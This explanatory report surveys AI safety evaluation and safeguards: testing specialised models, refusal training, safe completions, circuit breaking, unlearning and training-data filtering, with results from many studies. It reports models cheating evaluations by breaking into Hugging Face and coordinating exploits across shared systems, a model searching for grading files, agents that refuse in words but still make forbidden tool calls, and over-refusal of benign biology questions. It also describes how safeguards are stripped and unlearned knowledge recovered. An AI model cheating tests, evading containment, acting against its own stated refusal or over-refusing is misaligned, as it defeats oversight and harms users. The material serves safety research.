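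Evaluations can also overestimate a model's abilities when it cheats, as OpenAI's models did by breaking into Hugging Face. Beam searched its test environment for files that might contain the grading rules or expected answers, though Reflection AI says it found nothing useful. Successful cheating on a biology test would make a model look better at biology than it is, but it would also reveal skill in another area.

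### Should developers train a model for the dangerous task?

If further training is the strongest form of elicitation, developers could train a copy of a new model to be as good as possible at one dangerous task, then test the copy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, argued for this in 2025 in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*. He wrote that developers underestimate the risk of their models because they don't test these copies. At the time, he wrote, only OpenAI had committed to such tests, and he could find little evidence that it was running them.

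The argument for testing a specialised version is strongest for open-weight models. Reflection AI ran its biology tests with each model's recommended settings and highest level of reasoning, as a careful ordinary user would, but anyone who downloads Beam can also train it on whatever text they like. For a closed model, it matters whether customers can pay for further training. Bowen and colleagues noted in 2025 that Google let users train Gemini 1.5 on any data. If a developer offers no such service and keeps the weights secure, an attacker can't make the specialised version, and testing it mainly shows how bad a theft would be.

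Even if no one steals a model, later models may gain the same abilities through general improvement. Anthropic says that any hacking skill in its model Claude Sonnet 5 probably comes from general ability, not targeted training. If so, the model's cybersecurity scores show what a model can do without that training. A version trained for hacking would probably score higher, and Anthropic could use the difference to estimate roughly what its next general-purpose model might be able to do.

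One objection is that each dangerous task needs its own training data, training run and subject experts, and a developer has to fit all of this in shortly before a release. A commenter on Adler's post adds that nobody can test the most capable version of a model at release, because outsiders will go on building better scaffolds for it. That is true, but a developer can still test a stronger version than the one it is about to sell. This usually takes little computing power compared with pretraining, as the survey by Davidson and colleagues showed. Expert time and suitable data are more likely to limit it.

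The more serious objection is that the test creates the hazard it is supposed to measure. A model trained to be good at biological weapons is worth stealing, and so are the examples used to train it. A model trained for cyberattacks may also escape on its own. According to a timeline of the Hugging Face incident cited by CSIS, OpenAI's models had used shared systems to coordinate exploits weeks before the incident. OpenAI fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training, but within days the models had found a way to communicate again. If a company can't contain an ordinary model during training, it should hesitate to build one that is especially good at breaking out.

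Developers can reduce this danger by training on harmless tasks that need the same skills, such as work with a virus that doesn't cause disease. This makes the evaluation less accurate, since a model that improves at the harmless task may not improve equally at the dangerous one. The choice between harmless and dangerous training tasks also depends on who else could build the specialised version. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with the data and some computing power can build it, so the developer adds little danger by building it first under tight security. If the model is closed, the developer's copy might be the only one.

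OpenAI provides the clearest public example of such a test, though its commitment has weakened. In April, Fortune (2025) reported Adler's criticism that the company's revised safety framework no longer required tests of models after further training. That summer, OpenAI still trained its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might, to see whether it would reach the company's threshold for dangerous ability. METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, but OpenAI had asked only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. There is little public evidence that other leading developers routinely run such tests.

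## What does safety training change, and what does it leave in place?

A helpful-only model and the public product built from the same base usually have much the same knowledge. They differ mostly in safety training, the part of post-training that shapes how a model responds to harmful requests. For years this mainly meant refusal training, and most of the evidence about what safety training leaves in place comes from models trained that way.

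### From judging requests to judging answers

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained its reasoning models o1 and o3 to refuse. The company wrote a policy for each kind of sensitive request. It gave a model a request and the policy, asked it to decide whether to comply, and recorded its reasoning and answer. A second model checked these examples against the policy and discarded the unsafe ones. OpenAI then trained the new model on the rest but left the policy out of the prompt, so that the model would learn to apply the policy without being shown it. In a second stage, the model responded to many more requests, and OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward it for refusing when it should.

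The weakness of safety training is that refusal depends on how the model interprets the request. In one example, two prompts asked o3 for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. o3 answered in full when the prompt read like an engineering exercise, but refused when it sounded a little more suspicious.

OpenAI introduced a different method, safe completions, with GPT-5. The model learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. In the second stage, two graders score the answer from 0 to 1, one for helpfulness (h) and one for safety (s), and the reward is their product:

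r = h × s

The scores in this table are invented, but they show how the formula works for a question with both harmless and harmful uses.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full working detail | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General explanation with safer alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| The same explanation plus one borderline detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

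A seriously unsafe answer gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets little. The last row shows a possible weakness, which is that the model can gain by including a borderline detail if the safety grader deducts only a little for it. The request still matters, because OpenAI's policy requires the model to refuse anyone who states a clear intention to do harm.

To test the method, OpenAI trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion version gave safer answers to dual-use questions and was more helpful. On 620 prompts about biological risk, the two versions were equally safe, but the safe-completion version scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

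The gains look larger in a comparison of o3 with GPT-5. Graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe biology answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. But the two models differ in many ways besides their safety training. In biology, the controlled comparison shows more helpful answers with no measured loss of safety, while the evidence that the method itself makes a model safer is weaker. OpenAI also ran these tests itself. Partial answers can still reveal too much, as some of GPT-5.5's did in SecureBio's tests.

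### The wrapper

Neither method is designed to delete knowledge from a model. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied what happens to an old ability when further training seems to replace it. They used networks small enough to inspect. One had learned to count how often certain letters, mostly a, appeared in a string. The researchers then trained it to count b instead, using strings that always contained one more b than a.

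As a shortcut, a network that had seen very little of b kept counting a and adjusted the result. It appeared from its output to have stopped counting a, but the researchers could still read that count from its internal activity, and removing as few as 5 to 15 of its units restored the old behaviour. They call the added adjustment a wrapper.

The researchers then tried something closer to safety training, using small language models that write children's stories. They trained the models to include plot twists, then trained them to stop. With one method, only 12% of the stories still had a twist, the same share as for a model that had never seen twists in pretraining. A difference between the two models appeared only when the researchers trained both to write twists.

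| Training steps | Model that had learned to stop writing twists | Model that had never seen them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The first model relearned much faster, which suggests that most of the ability was still there. The effect depended on how the researchers trained the models, and larger changes to the weights sometimes altered the old ability itself. None of these models was a chatbot with real safety training, so the experiments make the wrapper idea plausible for such chatbots but don't establish it.

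Later work on chat models mostly supports it. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, where a refusal would begin. Making a model without safety training start its answers with refusal words made it nearly as safe as a trained one, and the training protected much less once an answer had started some other way. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models this way, though it presents a training method that spreads the change over a longer passage in which the model assesses the request.

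Other studies also find that models keep knowledge they refuse to share. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), models correctly answered many multiple-choice questions from WMDP, the quiz on weapons-related knowledge, but refused the same questions without the answer options. This also happens with harmless knowledge. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), models trained to follow instructions refused 23.9% of sensitive questions about culture in 16 countries, compared with 12.4% of benign ones. For some of the refused questions, the model's internal probabilities still matched data from people in those countries. The refusals depended on how developers had trained a model, not on its size.

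Refusal training can also damage what a model knows, if only by accident. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trained models to refuse dangerous requests and to decline questions they couldn't answer. The models lost general ability and factual accuracy when the safety training came first, but kept both when it came second. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) complicates the idea that safety training affects only the first few tokens of an answer. It found that signs of harmfulness inside a model became easier to detect the further the model got into a harmful answer, even though refusals happen mainly at the start.

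The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that researchers have shown a separable refusal mechanism only in particular families of models. That seems right. There is good evidence that refusal training usually leaves dangerous knowledge in place, but weaker evidence about how shallow the refusal behavior is.

### What lies behind the refusal grows

If dangerous knowledge remains after safety training, testing a model with and without its safeguards can show how much of that knowledge refusals block. Some of the researchers who had urged developers to run such tests built software for them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) tested two families of open-weight models, Llama 3 (1 billion to 405 billion weights) and Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion to 72 billion). The researchers removed the safeguards either by further training or by editing the weights directly, and compared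 each model before and after.

Nobody has published a set of truly dangerous questions with expert answers, and publishing one would be a hazard. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore multiplied two substitutes:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of WMDP questions that the model gets right. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that it answers. The safety gap is the difference between the result without safeguards and the result with them.

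In biology, accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. Compliance changed enormously. Most of the original models answered fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while those without safeguards answered up to 95%. Because accuracy stayed the same, the formula simplifies to

safety gap = accuracy × (compliance without safeguards − compliance with them)

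Suppose that removing the safeguards raises compliance from 4% to 90% in both the smallest and the largest model. Multiplying this rise by each model's quiz score, 55% for the smallest and 85% for the largest, gives gaps of about 0.47 and 0.73. The gaps differ only because the largest model knows more. These figures understate the growth, because guessing alone scores 25% on a four-choice quiz. After a standard correction for guessing, the two scores correspond to knowing about 40% and 80% of the answers.

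With safeguards in place, most of the Llama models scored below 0.05 regardless of size. A developer who tested only the finished models could therefore conclude that the larger ones were no more dangerous, even though general progress had roughly doubled the relevant knowledge behind the refusals. Better reasoning or a search tool should have a similar effect on any model whose refusals stay the same, but the toolkit compared models of different sizes and did not test such additions.

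The estimate is rough because a model may do worse on dangerous questions than on harmless quiz questions, in which case the formula exaggerates the danger. Two model families are too few to establish a general rule, and neither had safeguards designed to survive tampering. Removing the safeguards through further training also lowered the quality of answers to harmless questions, by 10 to 30 percentage points in most Llama models and by less in the larger ones. Removing them by editing the weights had almost no such effect, which fits the idea that refusal is somewhat separate from a model's other abilities.

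### Scrambling the processing

Circuit breaking, a method introduced in 2024, tries to interfere with the ability itself. As a model reads and writes, each layer produces a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. Circuit breaking changes these numbers, whereas refusal training rewards certain words at the end of the process.

The researcher starts with two copies of a model, freezes one, and trains the other on a mixture of harmful and benign text. Let h₀ be the internal representation in the frozen copy and h the representation of the same text in the copy under training. Training tries to minimise

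a × max(0, cos(h, h₀)) on harmful text + b × ‖h − h₀‖ on benign text

The first term measures how closely the two representations point in the same direction. It is largest when they match and zero when they have nothing in common, so training pushes the processing of harmful text away from what the original model would have done. The second term is the distance between the representations of benign text, and it keeps ordinary processing as it was. The numbers a and b set the balance between the two aims.

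Refusal depends on a model recognizing a bad request and declining it, usually in the first few words of its answer. A circuit breaker should take effect whenever the model's internal processing starts to resemble the harmful examples, even if the request looked innocent or the answer is well under way. The output may then become nonsense instead of a polite refusal.

Circuit breaking relies on the model representing harmful and benign material differently. *Any-Depth Alignment* gives some reason to expect this, but dual-use material is probably as hard to separate this way as it is with refusals. Circuit breaking also scrambles the model's use of knowledge without deleting the knowledge itself, and *Deep Ignorance* combined the method with data filtering.

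### Do refusals carry over to actions?

In a conversation, a model declines a request by writing a refusal. A model acting as an agent can also call tools, for example to transfer money or open a patient's record. Nothing forces its tool calls to match its text, so it can write a refusal and still make the call.

Most safety tests would miss this because they grade only text. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the reasoning version of GPT-5 responded safely to 99.5% to 99.9% of prompts containing known jailbreaks, depending on the subject. Those figures cover only what the model wrote. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) cites a survey of 210 safety benchmarks, none of which scored refusals and tool calls together.

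One study gave six leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulated tools for work in six regulated fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals. All six sometimes refused a request in words while making the forbidden tool call anyway. This still happened 219 times in the runs where standing instructions told the model to check that each action was authorised, which were about a third of the study's 17,420 runs. Changing the wording of the instructions moved the share of runs without a forbidden call by 21 percentage points in the least affected model and 57 in the most affected. Software that blocked the calls reduced leaks of personal data, but the models attempted the calls just as often. Most of the harmful scenarios used jailbreaks, so the results are weaker evidence about plain requests.

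Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured how often a refusal fails to transfer. They wrote matched versions of each harmful request, one for ordinary chat and others for a model with tools. They counted only the requests that a model had refused in chat, and calculated

transfer failure = requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call / requests refused in chat

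Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat, but when it had tools, it made unsafe tool calls for about 150 of those 289.

| Open-weight model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Transfer failure | Transfer failure with safety reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 3% |
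| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 4% |

Command R's low figure is misleading because part of its apparent safety came from using tools infrequently, even for benign requests. The model called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe, and it called tools for fewer than half of the benign requests. The requests were also worded differently for models with tools, naming the tool to use, which may account for some of the difference.

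Gupta and colleagues also found that the internal signal associated with refusal was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. Restoring the signal to its level in chat prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe tool calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from using tools.

More training on written refusals doesn't reliably cut harmful calls while preserving benign ones. In the successful runs in *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), models made fewer harmful calls and still made 94.9% to 99.0% of the benign ones. But another model made only 80.7% of the benign calls, and two others stopped making benign calls altogether.

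Training a model to be a better agent can leave the same gap. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) trained an agent to operate a computer. When the training examples showed only how to complete tasks, the agent succeeded at 49.0% of ordinary tasks but avoided only 6.7% of attacks in a safety test. The paper's explanation is that examples of finished tasks never show an agent when to stop. Adding examples of how to handle risks raised both task success, to 53.2%, and attack avoidance, to 13.0%, which is still very low.

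A model can also look safe in chat only because it lacks the tool to carry out a request, and that safety disappears when a developer connects the tool. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) warns evaluators not to count a model as refusing when it only says that it lacks the right tool.

There is less evidence about long tasks. The agents that Gupta and colleagues tested had no memory or planning software. In AgentHarm, an earlier test of agents, some refusals came only after a model had already used several tools. A late refusal in a conversation can still withhold the important part of an answer, but an agent that refuses late has already carried out the earlier steps. Splitting up a task can also hide its purpose. Cartagena and Teixeira cite a study in which sequences of individually harmless tool calls produced a harmful result more than 90% of the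 time.

### Refusing the right things in biology

A model that refused every biology question would be safe but useless, so SecureBio's BioTIER test measures both failures to refuse dangerous questions and refusals of harmless ones. Fifteen specialists wrote its 542 prompts and sorted them into three tiers (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, *BioTIER*, 2026).

| Tier | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
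|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe avoidance | 249 | Almost nobody |
| Dual-use biomedical research | 149 | Verified researchers |
| Related biology | 144 | Everyone |

A model serving ordinary users should refuse prompts in the first two tiers and answer those in the third. SecureBio gave each prompt ten times to each of 52 models from ten developers. The models refused between 5.6% (DeepSeek-V3.1) and 96.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the hazardous prompts. Most models answered more than 98% of the benign prompts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%, the lowest share of any model. Its mistaken refusals were concentrated in subjects such as virology and biosafety, where the test deliberately includes harmless questions that sound risky.

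Even the four best models answered some hazardous prompts they should have refused, and 42% to 45% of those prompts came from a single theme, which the researchers don't name. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in that theme. Protection also varied within model families. GPT-5 refused 73.4% of the hazardous prompts, while the smaller GPT-5 mini refused 46.9%.

When SecureBio repeated the test, several models had changed after release.

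| Model | Period in 2026 | Hazardous prompts refused | Benign prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | May to July | 45.5% → 73.5% | Almost unchanged |
| GPT-5.5 | May to July | 67.2% → 52.3% | Almost unchanged |
| Grok 4.20 | May to July | 80.2% → 68.0% | Almost unchanged |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May to July | 94.9% → 95.0% | Almost unchanged |
| Grok 4.7 | October to November | 88.5% → about 80% | Rose slightly |
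| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29 October to 5 November | About 99% throughout | 37.3% → 56.7% |

In a week, Claude Opus 5.5 went from answering about 54 of the 144 benign prompts to about 82, with almost no drop in its refusals of hazardous ones. SecureBio attributes this change, and a change in Grok 4.7, to blocks that the developers' systems apply outside the model. Gemini's refusals also shifted from the model declining to the system around it blocking. BioTIER therefore measures the whole service a user gets, and a high score doesn't show that safety training produced it. An open-weight model run at home has no such system. The best open-weight model in the study, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, refused 47.1% of the hazardous prompts.

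A strict model offers little protection if another model will answer the same prompt. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 hazardous prompts, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. But SecureBio recorded whether a model answered, not whether the answer was right, and the permissive models were mostly older, smaller or open-weight. The test also used single English prompts without jailbreaks, so it measured how models respond to people who ask directly and don't try again.

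## Can dangerous knowledge be removed or never learned?

A jailbreak can't release knowledge that a model doesn't have. Developers can try to remove dangerous knowledge after training, which researchers call unlearning, or use data filtering to keep it out of the training text. Unlearning takes far less computing power because it starts from a finished model, but most unlearning methods so far have hidden knowledge instead of removing it.

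### Training a model to forget

Unlearning is done through more training. Researchers assemble a "forget" set of text about the dangerous subject and a "retain" set of ordinary text, such as Wikipedia articles. The training disrupts how the model processes the forget set and is meant to leave its processing of the retain set unchanged.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced a popular method of this kind, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), along with the WMDP quiz. Like circuit breaking, RMU changes a model's internal representations. With h and h₀ again standing for the representations of a token in the model under training and in a frozen copy, training tries to minimise

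‖h − c × u‖² on forget text + α × ‖h − h₀‖² on retain text

Here u is a random direction chosen before training, and c sets how far along it the target lies. The first term is smallest when all dangerous text produces the same meaningless representation, which leaves the later layers no useful information. The second term protects ordinary text, as in circuit breaking, and α sets the balance between the two. RMU pulls the representation of dangerous text towards one fixed point, whereas circuit breaking only pushes it away from the original.

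Suppose each representation had only two numbers and the target was (6, 8). A dangerous token represented by (2, 5) would add 4² + 3² = 25 to the loss, and training would reduce this by moving the token's representation towards the target. An ordinary token whose representation drifted from (1, 1) to (1, 2) would add α × 1 to the loss.

RMU can look very effective. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, it cut a 14-billion-weight model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 79.2% to 22.9%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on a selection from MMLU, a broad academic quiz, fell from 79.7% to 72.7%. But the balance between forgetting and retaining is hard to set. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) tried RMU on four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, using a score that combined forgetting with retained general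 knowledge. RMU clearly improved the score for one model and barely changed it for the other three. The best value of α differed a lot between models, and a variant that adjusted α automatically did better on three models but scored zero on the fourth.

An unlearned model may also answer dangerous questions incorrectly instead of refusing them. *Mark, Don't Erase* removed the answer options and asked for written answers, and the RMU model refused almost nothing and got 91.2% of the dangerous questions wrong. But a wrong answer can still contain real procedures or quantities. On the 142 questions whose correct answers would be directly usable for harm, at least one of three automated graders found usable hazardous detail in 38.7% of the RMU model's responses. That is much less than the original model's 88.7%, but far more than the RMU model's quiz score would suggest.

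### Removed or only hidden?

A low score after unlearning may mean that the model has lost the knowledge or that it still has the knowledge but can't retrieve it. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) proposes a way to tell the difference. The tester has the model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, then retrains it on only some of them. Because the facts are unrelated, this retraining can't teach the model the others. If the model can then answer questions about those too, the knowledge was still in its weights after unlearning.

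The measure is

recovery = accuracy on the other facts after retraining / accuracy on them before unlearning

Attacks recovered at least 88% of the model's original accuracy on knowledge from pretraining for every unlearning method tested, including RMU, when the unlearning had left the model's other abilities in good condition. A model that had originally answered 60% of the questions correctly would be back to at least 53%. A failed attack would prove less than a successful one, because a stronger attack might still recover the facts. Some tests of unlearning first teach a model invented facts and then remove them, which may exaggerate how well a method works on facts from pretraining.

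Hidden knowledge can come back without anyone trying to recover it. People often compress a model to run on cheaper hardware by rounding each weight to one of a small number of values, a process called quantization. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reported that this alone could restore much of what a model had supposedly forgotten. In one example, about 89% of the knowledge was present after compression. Unlearning methods change each weight very little in order to preserve the model's other abilities, so rounding can give the original and altered weights the same value, which erases the change.

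*Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) estimates how the changes made by unlearning compare with the gaps between rounding values in a model with 8 billion weights. In a common 4-bit format, the closest rounding values are about 0.00084 apart. Unlearning that spreads its changes over the whole network and does little damage elsewhere can move a typical weight by only about 0.000002, roughly 1/380 of that gap. If the weights lay evenly between the rounding points, about one in 380 would round to a different value after unlearning.

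The measured effects were smaller and less regular than this calculation suggests. These are some of the results for accuracy on WMDP questions.

| Unlearning method | Model and subject | Original | After unlearning | After compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Llama, biology | 76.3% | 26.0% | 31.0% |
| NPO | Llama, biology | 76.3% | 44.3% | 42.3% |
| SimNPO | Qwen, cybersecurity | 53.7% | 27.0% | 40.3% |
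| MANSU | Llama, biology | 76.3% | 43.0% | 39.0% |

Gradient ascent trains a model to do worse on the forget set, and NPO and SimNPO train it to treat the dangerous answers as undesirable. After compression, half of what SimNPO had suppressed in Qwen came back. In most other cases, compression changed the score by a few percentage points or not at all, and sometimes it lowered the score further. The 26.0% in the first row is not much of a success, because the model lost almost all its general knowledge, with accuracy on MMLU falling from 60.3% to 23.5%.

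### Finding where the knowledge is

Sadhu and colleagues' method, MANSU, first estimates how much each part of the network contributes to the dangerous answers. It then alters only about 3% of the weights, making each change large enough to survive rounding when the model is compressed. On Llama, this lowered accuracy in biology and did little harm to the MMLU score, which fell to 57.3%. Altering a random part of the network of the same size made the model forget less and lowered its MMLU score to 47.0%, which is reasonable evidence that the knowledge is somewhat concentrated. But after MANSU, Qwen still answered 58.1% of the biology questions correctly, down from 80.3%. Changes that survive compression also may not survive retraining.

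*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) investigated why retraining undoes unlearning so easily by analysing the patterns of internal activity that dangerous text produces. The strongest patterns corresponded to broad terms such as "virus" and "RNA", and even to words such as "the", all of which are common in harmless text. Weaker patterns held the specific technical content. Existing unlearning methods put 33% to 41% of the analysed weight changes into the 50 strongest patterns, and an attacker's retraining put 34% there. These methods therefore damage general abilities, and what they change is what retraining naturally restores.

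RepSelect reduces the changes along the strongest patterns before it applies them. If λᵢ is the strength of pattern i and λ_min is the strength of the weakest pattern on the list (usually 512 patterns long), then

new change along pattern i = old change × λ_min / λᵢ

The weakest pattern keeps all of its change, while a pattern 100 times as strong keeps 1%. Most of the edit then affects material specific to the forget set, and only about 6% of it is in the 50 strongest patterns.

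Sondej and colleagues tested the method on three models with 8 to 16 billion weights and five forget sets, two of them from WMDP. After unlearning, they retrained each model ten times over on a few hundred related examples. In biology, Llama assigned the correct answers a probability of 1.7% before retraining and at most 3.3% after it. General knowledge fell by no more than 2%. Across all the tests, the drop in targeted knowledge that remained after retraining was 4 to 40 times as large as with the best rival method.

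That ratio overstates the improvement. The researchers stopped every method once it had disturbed ordinary text by a small fixed amount, and within that limit NPO and RMU had unlearned almost no biology. The comparison is fair, but almost any success looks large compared with a result close to zero. The attack was also small, since the biology forget set had 567 examples and the attacker had 282, while someone retraining a real model could use thousands of scientific papers. RepSelect is the best evidence so far that unlearning can be more than superficial, but it hasn't shown that a model can lose a whole field this way.

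### Leaving the knowledge out

*Deep Ignorance* instead trained new models on text without the unwanted knowledge. The researchers came from AISI, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, which trains and studies open models. They wanted a model that did not know the biology that WMDP tests but was otherwise normal.

The researchers began with 24,453 scientific papers on the subjects that WMDP covers and used a language model to extract about 6,000 characteristic terms. Software then searched more than 400 million training documents for those terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, 91.58% of the main collection, stayed in without further checks. A classifier, a small model trained on 198,184 labelled documents, could then check the rest and keep those that were harmless despite containing the terms. Running the classifier took 0.83% as much computing as training the main language model.

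The "strong filter" discarded every document that the keyword search flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main pretraining stage and 9.36% of those in a shorter final stage with more specialised text. The "weak filter" did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it used the classifier to check the flagged documents and removed only 4.96% of all documents there. The classifier labelled nearly half of the flagged documents in that stage as harmless, which shows that a keyword list is crude when used alone.

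The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed only in how their training data was filtered, so any difference in their knowledge must have come from the filtering. This makes the study much easier to interpret than a comparison of two commercial models.

A model with no relevant knowledge can score 46% on WMDP by always picking the longest answer. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also tested each answer separately so that the model couldn't compare the options. In that second format, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering barely changed their general abilities, although the strong filter slightly lowered MMLU scores.

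The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by training them on the papers the quiz was based on. This training ran for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, which took some 17 hours on two advanced chips. The filtered models learned some of the material but remained noticeably worse than the unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards had generally withstood dozens to hundreds of steps. An unfiltered model with circuit breaking returned to its original level after a small amount of the same training. Even training on Wikipedia articles with no dangerous biology undid circuit breaking, but it taught the filtered models nothing relevant.

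Ten thousand steps is not many in absolute terms. The researchers point out that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run several thousand more at little extra cost. Good training text may be harder to get. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, although their content is fairly harmless, and real weapons material would presumably take more expertise to assemble. That would hold back an individual or a small group more than a state with its own biologists. *Deep Ignorance* accordingly claims only that filtering makes a model resistant to tampering, and acknowledges that enough high-quality text would eventually overcome that resistance.

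The researchers also tried to go beyond keeping models ignorant by teaching them false biology. They had a language model insert errors into the 24,453 papers and added the altered papers to the training text. This did not work better than filtering alone, and training a filtered model on the false papers often raised its quiz scores. The researchers suspect that the papers made the model more familiar with biology in general, which helped it guess, and that errors introduced one document at a time were too inconsistent to form a coherent false belief.

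### When the model can look things up

Filtering keeps knowledge out of the weights, but the model can still use the same material when it is in the prompt. To measure this, the researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did little better than chance without the abstracts, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the right one. A search tool that found the right paper would have the same effect.

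The researchers note that anyone with such a tool could read the paper without a model, so the model might add little. That argument is good when one abstract contains the answer, but weaker when the hard part is knowing what to look for and combining many sources. In Active Site's trial, people with access to the whole internet and AI models still chose the wrong pieces of DNA.

Circuit breaking has roughly the opposite strengths, and a model trained with it did badly on these questions even when given the answer. Combining the two methods defended against more kinds of attack than either did alone.

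| Attack | Filtering | Circuit breaking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Further training on biology papers | Largely holds | Fails | Largely holds |
| Answer supplied in the prompt | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Further training, with the answer also supplied | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The last row shows the main limit of this approach. Further training disables the circuit breaking, and the supplied text then provides the knowledge that filtering kept out. No tested defense withstood both attacks together. An attacker who has the weights can do both, while someone using a closed model through its developer's service can usually only supply text.

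### Larger models and finer filters

The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small by current standards and were not trained as chatbots or agents. Even the unfiltered one answered only about half of the WMDP biology questions correctly. A leading model might learn more from the few relevant passages that a filter misses, and it might be better at inferring a missing fact from the surrounding science, as GPT-3.5 inferred Paris from a set of distances. Tests on one size of model can't show how quickly these problems grow as models get larger, and the study recommends testing filters at several sizes.

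The computation needed for filtering is less of an obstacle. A filter processes each document once, however large the model, while the computation needed for training rises with the number of weights. The 0.83% share would therefore shrink for a larger model trained on the same text.

Real weapons knowledge may also be harder to define than the material covered by a quiz. The researchers could build their filter from the papers that WMDP was based on, so they knew exactly what they wanted to remove. A developer worried about biological weapons has to decide which parts of microbiology to filter out, and if it later finds that it chose wrongly, it has to change the filter and train the model again.

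Filtering training data also seems to work better against dangerous facts than against harmful behaviour. Other researchers who removed toxic text from training data found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to push into harmful behaviour. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that the difference arises because a model can be abusive without precise knowledge, whereas it has to learn a scientific fact from its training data, often from a small number of documents. This explanation fits both sets of results but is still a hypothesis.

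Finer filters could remove less harmless text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) proposes filtering single tokens instead of whole documents, so a useful paper need not be lost because of one paragraph. Other researchers have proposed directing what a model learns from flagged text into a reserved group of weights during training. The developer could then delete those weights, or keep them for a restricted version of the model. The developer would choose in advance where the knowledge is stored, whereas MANSU has to find the relevant weights after training. Both methods still depend on someone flagging the right text.

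Little is publicly known about how much harmful material leading developers filter from their training text. *Deep Ignorance* found in 2025 that several of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had mentioned removing such material, but none gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, by what method, or how well it had worked. EleutherAI's account of *Deep Ignorance* attributes the secrecy to competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits, since describing a filter means describing the data. GPT-5.5 and the best open-weight models did well enough on SecureBio's troubleshooting test to show that their developers had not removed virology as a whole. But the test avoids openly hazardous material, so the developers may still have carefully filtered out the worst documents.

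### The case for keeping the knowledge

*Mark, Don't Erase*, from researchers at the Korean company NAVER, argues that developers should let a model learn about dangerous subjects, because it can refuse dangerous questions precisely only if it has learned enough to recognise which answers would be dangerous. The paper's method, Token Inoculation, therefore leaves hazardous text in the training data and labels it.

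First, a pretrained model is trained further on text from the biology papers behind WMDP. Software scores each sentence by whether its wording is closer to passages about manipulating organisms or to passages about treating patients, and puts a special marker before those that score as hazardous. In the main experiment, it marked 40.5% of the sentences. Next, the model is trained on dangerous questions, each of which appears in two examples, one with a reply that starts with the marker and gives the hazardous answer, and one with a refusal and no marker. The developer never inserts the marker when serving the public, so users should get the refusal.

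The main test used the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The first two columns of results come from multiple-choice quizzes and the last two from written answers.

| Method | Dangerous questions correct | Broad quiz correct | Harmless virology questions refused | Responses to dangerous questions with usable hazardous detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2% | 79.7% | 0% | 45.0% |
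| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% | 30.1% | 6.9% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 1.9% | 47.9% | 48.2% | 3.5% |
| RMU | 22.9% | 72.7% | 0% | 13.8% |

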